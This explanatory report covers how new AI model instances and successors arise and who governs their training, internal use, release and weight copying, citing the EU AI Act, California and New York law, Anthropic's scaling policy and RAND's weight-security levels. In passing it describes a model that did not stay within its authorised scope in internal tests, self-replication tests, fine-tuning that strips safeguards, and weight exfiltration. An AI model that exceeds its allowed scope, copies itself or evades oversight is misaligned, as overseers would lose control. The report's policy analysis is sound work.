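# Governing the creation of successor AI models: who may copy, deploy or count a new instance

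## What makes a new instance of an AI system?

A modern AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, is a set of files that its developer produces through a long and expensive computation called training. Anyone who holds the files can then copy them, alter them, load them onto other machines, or attach a stored record of earlier work. Each of these acts can bring another AI system into operation for a small fraction of what the training cost. Some of these systems are duplicates, while others are successors, which are models that someone trains from an earlier one or builds to replace it.

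Governing the creation of successor AI models involves asking who may authorize a new copy or version, where it may run, how many exist, and how an outsider could check that number. Most rules now in force apply to a model, a company or a chip, not to an individual copy. How far these rules reach depends on what a running system consists of, and on which part of it is new when people call it a new system.

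### The parts of a running system

The weights of a language model are the numbers that training produces. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a computer converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities suit the data and the developer's aims. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the model's files stay the same however many questions it answers. Two files with the same numbers are interchangeable, and nothing in either marks it as the original.

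Weights do nothing on their own. To run as a product, they need a runtime package: serving code that loads them onto chips and handles requests, settings such as the maximum answer length, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), tools such as web search, and safety filters. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction between weights and the software that runs them. One of its tasks requires an AI agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools so it can act over many steps) to set up copies of itself across a network of machines, where each copy is a served set of weights together with a running agent script.

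Memory state is whatever a running system has stored about its past work: the text of the current conversation, saved notes, logs, and caches of intermediate results. It can considerably affect how well a system performs, even when the weights stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that its new Claude Fable 5 played the card game Slay the Spire better when it could keep notes in a file. The notes improved its play three times as much as they improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, though the launch post does not give the scores.

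An instance is a combination of weights, package and memory state running together, and each can change while the others stay the same. If the operator swaps the weights, the conversation continues with a different model. Changing the package turns the same model into a different product, perhaps one that refuses requests the other would carry out. A system that loses its memory state has to start over, but if that state is copied to another machine, the same weights and package can resume the task there.

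### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on 9 June 2026, show how much difference the package alone can make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with them, describes them as two configurations of one new model with the same underlying weights. Fable 5 is for general use. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

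Most of those safeguards are programs separate from the model. The ones for cybersecurity work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anything the probe flags goes to a classifier, a separate language model used only for this task, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this downgrade soon after the launch but got a normal answer within days. A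 change to the filters is enough to explain this, without any change to the model's weights.

Even Fable 5 works differently depending on how people access it. In the web and mobile apps, the switch to Opus happens automatically and the user receives a notice (Anthropic, 2026). Programmers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they set up a fallback themselves.

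When the filters don't trigger, the two products perform almost identically. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. To test security work, Anthropic gave its models a collection of Firefox browser crashes and asked for working attack code. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, produced it in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no figure for Fable 5, but reasons that it performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on security tests because the classifiers fired consistently across them. If that is right, a user's chance of getting attack code from the same set of weights differs about tenfold depending on the software around it. This inference applies to users who don't try to evade the filters, and Anthropic calls evasion extremely difficult but not impossible.

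In a third test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the weights running a session sometimes changed in the middle of a task. On its 89 command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 averaged 88%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task, continuing the same session with the work already done. If those trials had scored at Opus 4.8's average and the others at Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have reached about 86.9% (0.791 × 88 + 0.209 × 82.7). The shortfall may be noise, but the filtered tasks may also have been harder than the rest, or switching models partway through may have lowered scores. The published averages are not enough to tell which.

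The border between weights and package is sometimes unclear. The first version of the June card, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, described hidden safeguards that Anthropic had designed against the building of rival AI models. These could work through prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Prompt modification belongs to the package. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving code adds to the model's activations as it runs, which changes the computation but not the files. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, so an operator who loads them for only some requests is, strictly speaking, running two models under one name. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and by 11 June the company had apologised and promised a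 visible fallback to Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). The model was called Fable 5 throughout.

The launch post also announced another configuration for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new model, again in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "sharing identical model weights". The number in each name identifies the weights, while the word identifies the package. Only vetted users may have direct access to Mythos 5.1, but it also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

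### How new instances and successors arise

The most common kind of new instance is a new session, which is a conversation or task with its own memory state. Opening a session doesn't copy the weights, because a single loaded model serves many users at once while the serving code keeps their contexts separate. The new session shares its weights and package with the other sessions on that model, and its memory starts empty unless the operator supplies saved notes. One user can also run several sessions at once. In Anthropic's multi-agent tests, for example, several Mythos 5 instances collaborated on a single task.

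When demand outgrows what one group of chips can serve, the operator loads the weights onto another group. The result is another replica, again with the same weights and normally the same package, while the memory states belong to whichever sessions it happens to serve. How much hardware this takes follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, usually called parameters when counted, takes about 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. One with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 54 gigabytes. The smaller model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while each replica of the larger model needs at least 14 such chips for its weights alone. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Fable 5 because Anthropic has not disclosed its parameter count, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*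 notes.

Copying the files exactly takes fewer resources than making a replica, since it needs only disk space. At one gigabit per second, the 1.05-terabyte model transfers in about two hours and twenty minutes, and the 54-gigabyte one in about seven minutes. Memory state stored as text is smaller still, at roughly four megabytes per million tokens of English. The copied files contain all of the original's weights but neither its package nor its memory. Someone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have the weights of Mythos 5 without the classifiers. The copy would still have anything that training put into the weights, including a learned tendency to refuse certain requests.

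Quantisation compresses a copy of a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. It rounds every number to the nearest value on a coarser scale. An 8-bit scale has 256 values, and a 4-bit scale has only 16. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks from 54 gigabytes to 13.5, before some small overhead, which makes it small enough for an ordinary laptop. Willison lists a post from November 2026 about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model of that size, on his laptop. Every number in the compressed file derives from the original, and the copy behaves similarly but not identically. The two files no longer match byte for byte, so a check that looks for known files would miss the compressed copy.

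Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. If it adjusts all the weights, the result is a new file as large as the old one, with most numbers slightly changed. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the old file unchanged. In the common low-rank method, the correction to a *d* × *d* table of weights is the product of two thin tables, *d* × *r* and *r* × *d*. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, the thin tables hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67.1 million in the original table. A successor can therefore circulate as a small supplement that is useless without the original model. It can also be less restrained than the original. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls on AI at the point of use, that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while those that a platform applies from outside can persist.

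Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. A developer collects the model's answers and trains a new model to imitate them. The two models share no files and may differ in size and design, but the new one reproduces some of the old one's behaviour. Anyone with a customer account can start collecting answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude this way, and worries that the resulting models could lack appropriate safeguards.

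A model trained from scratch shares the least with earlier models. The developer starts with random numbers, so any continuity comes from the data, the code and the staff's experience. Such models still usually inherit something from others. The training data for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, included synthetic data from other models. A training run also produces more than one model. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training, releases the final one to the public, and keeps versions for testing, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

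### What existing controls were for

Compute governance means steering AI through the chips and computing power it requires. Its typical tool is a threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places additional duties on its developer. Such thresholds mainly address permission, meaning who may train a model this large and on what terms. Export rules on chips also govern location, but of hardware rather than models. Ansari observes that compute thresholds regulate the trained model and do not cover its use. A copied file, a further replica and a new session add no training compute, so the threshold does not count them. It also does not measure the abilities a model gains after training from tools, stored memory and repeated attempts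 at a problem, which Ansari argues are a growing share of the model's abilities.

Weight security protects a model's weight files against theft, or exfiltration, which means their unauthorised transfer out of the place that holds them. It began as a response to the question of where the weights are located. It is very important for Fable 5, because a thief would get the weights without the filters. Anthropic concedes that a highly sophisticated state attacker, in a determined attempt, could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not believe such attackers were prioritising this. Even perfect weight security would not limit how many copies the developer could make on its own premises.

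Deployment control determines who may use a running system, for what, and under which safeguards. Examples include the vetting of Mythos 5's partners, Fable 5's classifiers, and Anthropic's rule that it must retain all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. These measures constrain people who use Anthropic's service, but not someone who runs the weights elsewhere.

For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the questions of permission, location and number have separate answers. Anthropic's permissions differ between the two products, although the US government's export directive of June 2026, described in the National Law Review, covered both. Little is public about where the weights are held. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the end of that month, it named its own platform and apps, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Customers can learn from this where to buy access,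 but not which data centres hold the weights. The number of instances depends on whether one counts stored copies, replicas or sessions. If one stored copy feeds 50 replicas, each with 200 open sessions, the count is one, 50 or 10,000. Compute governance, weight security and deployment control were not designed to produce any of these counts.

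## Who must approve a successor model?

A developer makes three decisions about a successor before anyone outside can use it: whether to start the training run, whether to let its own staff and systems work with the result, and whether to release it. In the European Union and the United States, the developer's own managers normally make all three. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to assess and report risks, with duties that increase from the first decision to the last. None of these laws routinely requires a developer to get an official's permission before proceeding.

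### Starting the training run

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's safety policy, decide whether to train a model. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in version 3.4, the officer approves development and deployment decisions in light of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and which plans may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create.

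Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0. It would no longer halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. The AI commentator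 thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too, though it does not promise to.

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if either models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled or will soon double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

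On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this view on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judges with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Together, though, they make the promise to delay hard to apply, because the promise concerns a particular model and the declaration is about the whole company's pace. An outsider therefore cannot tell which successor, if any, would have to wait.

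That month, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of its next training run, from November to January 2027 to protect its weights better and improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. It will wait longer if those improvements fall short by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic therefore set the condition for starting and will also judge whether it has met it. Smaller research runs continued. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments and says that no incident prompted the delay.

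Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides. In September 2026, the company stated that safety cases should also precede further frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. This stage usually follows pretraining, so the check comes partway through a successor's development, after its base weights exist.

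California nearly regulated the start of training by law. SB 1047 would have required developers to meet several conditions before training a covered model, including having a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely and promptly, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after critics objected to mandates they considered heavy-handed. Its successor, SB 53, which the law firm Fisher Phillips describes as a strategic shift, has applied since January 2026. SB 53 omits the pre-training procedures, annual third-party audits and shutdown requirement, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

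Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ training operations. The developer may have to do this before training ends, but does not have to wait for a reply. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance also commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. In New York, large developers will have to register before they develop a frontier model in the state, but they will not have to register each training run.

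### Using the model inside the company

Staff can start using a successor model weeks or months before any customer does. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and described three unreleased models the company had finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Still, Anthropic's staff were using its strongest models while customers had older ones.

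An internal instance can also carry more risk than a public one with the same weights, because its runtime package differs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's machines.

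Anthropic reviews models before it deploys them internally, a process covered in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The public learns the result later. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses risks of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, which may come well after staff first use the model. In its next regular Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain how it decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

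Two competent readers can disagree about whether a model has reached such a point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data, also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rule that takes effect only when the developer determines that a model has reached such a point depends heavily on how the developer interprets uncertain evidence.

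California and New York both impose duties at this stage, but neither requires the state's consent for internal use. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the main public report is not due for a model used only within the company. Large developers must still publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also review their assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" internally, and send the state a confidential summary of these risks every quarter. If a critical safety incident occurs, they have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

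Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines "extensively". Use would presumably be extensive if a model writes most of a company's code, but not if ten engineers try it out for an afternoon. The laws give no number of users, hours or tasks at which the duty begins, so the developer has to choose a threshold somewhere between these cases.

In the EU, the first question is whether the AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Matteo Pistillo argues in a 2025 paper on internal deployment that it does, and Kwon and Casper largely follow him. The Act applies to general-purpose models only when someone places them on the market, which would seem to exclude these models. But it applies to AI systems that someone either places on the market or puts into service, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply of a system "for own use". A model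 used inside a company needs a runtime package, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.

The research exemptions don't defeat this argument by themselves. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. On Pistillo's reading, it was not meant to protect the use of a model to speed up the development of commercial models, because that is product work. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it ends once real internal use begins.

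The wording supports much of this reading, but its last step is weaker than the others. Recital 97 is part of the Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which can't create a duty on its own. The recital excludes a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports Pistillo's reading for the largest models. But it leaves out models that a developer uses before release only for research, development and prototyping, and a developer could argue that this covers a model helping to build its successor. Pistillo's case is therefore strongest for a systemic-risk model that does everyday work across a company, and weaker for one that only a research team uses.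 In both cases, "own use" must take place in the Union, so a model that runs in an American data centre for American staff may stay outside the Act until it, or a product that contains it, reaches Europe.

Kwon and Casper accept that most internal models would count as placed on the market once the developer integrates them into a working system. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that European regulators will receive little detail about internal-only models because the Code's detailed Model Reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market. The detailed report should be due at integration if integration counts as placing the model on the market. If the report isn't due then, the Act reaches internal models less fully than Pistillo's argument suggests. Kwon and Casper call key boundaries of the Act untested.

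Even if coverage were clearer, timing would remain a problem. Public products tend to come in fixed versions because customers need compatibility, but an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while adding new tools. By March it may be considerably more capable, though no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure. One assessed model can also split into several variants that develop separately. The Code of Practice tries to deal with this by requiring developers to update their report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their safety justification has been "materially undermined", though they still decide what is material. For example, new tools or more computing power at the point of use could undermine it.

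Regulators also have trouble finding out which models exist. An internal model need not generate the user complaints, independent tests and press coverage that draw attention to a public one. This would weaken even the strong powers proposed in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would prohibit them from deploying a model without complying. But officials can only request material from a developer they know about, and the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in-house for years without the prohibition applying.

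This analysis shows what the laws would permit, but it does not establish that any company has deliberately used the gaps. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who alleges that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's stricter promises about internal use are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change on its own.

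### Releasing the model

Release is the most regulated step, although California mainly requires developers to publish information. Before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer must post a transparency report on its website, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. New York's law has a similar rule. The developer doesn't need the state to approve the report. The EU's Code requires a Model Report with evaluation results when a developer places a model on the market, also without an approval step. A US federal executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary vetting before release.

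China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials examine the service before it opens, so the filing works much like a licence. The same rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The system therefore controls the last of the three decisions but leaves the first two largely to the developer.

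A decision not to release a model can leave its weights in use, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned a public release for October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model (the weights that pretraining produces, before later stages shape how the model behaves) for further training, so it could still make another model from it.

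OpenAI made this decision itself, and the American laws require very little when a developer shelves a release. California's transparency report was not due because no third party received the model. The quarterly summaries would cover risks from the model's internal use, but they would be confidential. A licensing rule that applied only at release would not have changed much, because OpenAI never released the model. The decision that mattered for the successor was to keep training the base model, and a regulator would have needed authority over training or internal use to review it.

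### When a changed model counts as new

If OpenAI retrains that base model and releases the result under another name, whether the law treats it as a new model depends on the jurisdiction. SB 53, as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), requires a transparency report for "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Act sets no figure for "substantially" but requires each large developer to describe in its own framework how it determines when a change is big enough to require disclosure.

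An exact copy of the weights is neither new nor modified, so copying a model a thousand times creates no new reporting duty under this test. It is less clear whether a different runtime package counts as a modification. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but very different safeguards. Nothing has been modified if only the weights matter, but the difference might be substantial if the test considers what users can do with each product. California lets the developer choose between these views, within whatever criteria it has published.

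Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same provider later does to that model, before or after release. If OpenAI retrained the GPT-6.1 base, the result would count as a later stage of the same model, even under a new name. OpenAI would have to keep the model's risk assessment and documentation current, but would not have to start over as it would for a new model.

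If another company makes the change, the guidelines use a number. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

A company that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning crosses the threshold and takes on a provider's duties for its modification, while one that uses 9 × 10²⁴ does not. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

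The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative, and an outsider with access to computing records could check it. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training, so a company could produce many unsafe variants without becoming the provider of a new model. California's test, which applies to frontier developers, could catch a dangerous change that takes little computing power, but it depends on the developer's own criteria and judgment. Kwon and Casper describe the same trade-off for internal use. Rules about what a system does fit the risk better, while fixed thresholds are easier to verify and harder to evade.

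### Should approval be mandatory?

The developer with the most detailed published rules for itself now argues that self-imposed rules are not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring frontier companies to assess risks when they begin training a new model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. According to Diario TI's summary, he argues that compliance should be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignores good practice could endanger the public.

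A careful company would also lose less by waiting if an approval rule bound its competitors at the same time. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it can't promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally, and that the best way to implement them would probably be for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. Other industries already face outside review before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies submit trial protocols before they test on people, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

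Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successor, with an exception for safety work. He suggests 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying out 14 days. For a model that finished training on 15 July 2026, the voluntary wait would have ended on 29 July, and the proposed legal one between 13 September and 13 October. Anthropic finished its next internal model in August or September, so the 14-day wait would have taken up only part of the gap between models, while the longer one could have kept the July model out of most of the work on the next. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stricter rule that would make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. These periods are easier to enforce than a judgment about safety because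 an inspector mainly needs to know when training ended and what each model was used for.

Opponents fear a slow bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep rivals out. Amodei replied that this depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions for those below a certain revenue or training budget. But a small company that grew enough to compete at the frontier would lose its exemption and face the full approval requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders. The suspicion therefore has some basis, even if Anthropic is sincere in proposing the exemptions.

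The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports two criticisms of an open letter in which AI workers asked for government help in pacing development. Critics say that the industry is asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, and that American restraint would help China. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can hold back briefly without a law. It is much weaker evidence that a company would wait a year while its competitors kept training, which is when a common rule would matter most. The worry about China applies more to long delays than to short ones, and Amodei wants to pair domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips.

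Some people who favour regulation doubt that officials could refuse approval. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a determined company could not game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Approval based on weak evidence could be worse than none, because it would give the developer an official endorsement. The power to refuse may also be narrow. Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, says that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set a very high bar for the government to block a company's AI systems, and would override significant parts of state law. Thezvi's own objection is to how much state law the bill would have overridden. Amodei's November essay asks for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI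 Exponential* argued in June that government should be able to block dangerous deployments, but that its powers should not become overly broad.

Regulators would have to decide which changes need approval. If every modified version needed it, a company that fine-tunes its internal models daily would file hundreds of applications a year, and regulators would have little time for any of them. A rule covering only public releases would have given officials no say over the further training of GPT-6.1's base model or over Anthropic's three unreleased models. A workable rule would probably cover the start of a large pretraining run and the first internal use of a model significantly more capable than the last. According to METR, Anthropic completed three notable internal models in about four months, which a well-staffed agency could plausibly examine. The agency would still need a way to notice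 when many small changes had added up to a model it had never approved.

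## Who may copy the weights inside a developer?

Deciding to train or use a successor model does not settle who may copy its weights. None of the laws in the previous section limits the number of copies or names who may make them, so the developer decides. Engineers need the weights on the clusters that serve customers, on test machines, and wherever the next round of training will run, and each of these places holds a copy that somebody could take.

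### Custody of the files

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with restricted access. One forgotten copy on a badly protected machine can defeat these precautions.

Most employees who use a model never need to read its files. A researcher can test the model's answers by sending questions to a program that holds the weights and returns only text. RAND recommends that even authorised staff work through such an interface, which should offer a few simple operations and no way to export the files.

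Some jobs require a new copy of the weights, such as opening another data centre. Under two-person approval, one employee requests the copy and a second authorised employee has to agree before the system releases the files. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, then can't get them alone. The protection weakens as the list of authorised people grows, because the number of pairs who could collude rises from 190 with 20 people to 19,900 with 200. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The rule also doesn't limit how many copies the company itself makes, since two authorised employees could approve a thousand in an afternoon.

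The last part of custody is the record, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, often 32 bytes long whatever the file's size. Changing one number in the weights changes the hash. The developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and its servers can refuse any file without a valid signature. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a ledger with an entry for every saved version of a model. Each time a server loads a model, it hashes the file and looks for the result in the ledger. The ledger is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results, until a single hash depends on every entry. Other systems keep the hashes they have seen and check later that the ledger still contains them, so anyone rewriting the record would have to break into many systems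 at once.

Such a ledger can show that a server is running an approved, unaltered model. It can't show copies made on machines outside the system, so the developer depends on the earlier controls to guard against them.

### Security levels and what developers claim

RAND's report also introduced the terms that security staff now use for weights. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

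| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | All copies on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; encrypted execution |
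| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but less about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centres, appeared in May 2026.

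In May 2025 Anthropic put into effect ASL-3, the third level on its own scale of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, allowlists of the programs staff computers may run, and preliminary limits on outbound data. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In its accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

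Anthropic's ASL-3 standard resembles RAND's SL3 but requires less protection against insiders. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced. An online critique, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the company doesn't meet even this standard. Part of the dispute is over the staff of data-centre companies, who may have physical access to the machines although Anthropic's policy doesn't class them as insiders.

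In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a state attacker might steal Mythos 5's weights. In RAND's terms, that amounts to saying that the model's security was below SL5, the top level of the scale.

The publicly confirmed losses that RAND listed in 2024 were all leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model close to GPT-4's performance. Both developers had already given the files to selected outsiders. RAND's list contains no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model from its developer's own servers, but the list stops in 2024, and a company can only confirm a theft that it has noticed and is willing to disclose.

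### Copies on other people's machines

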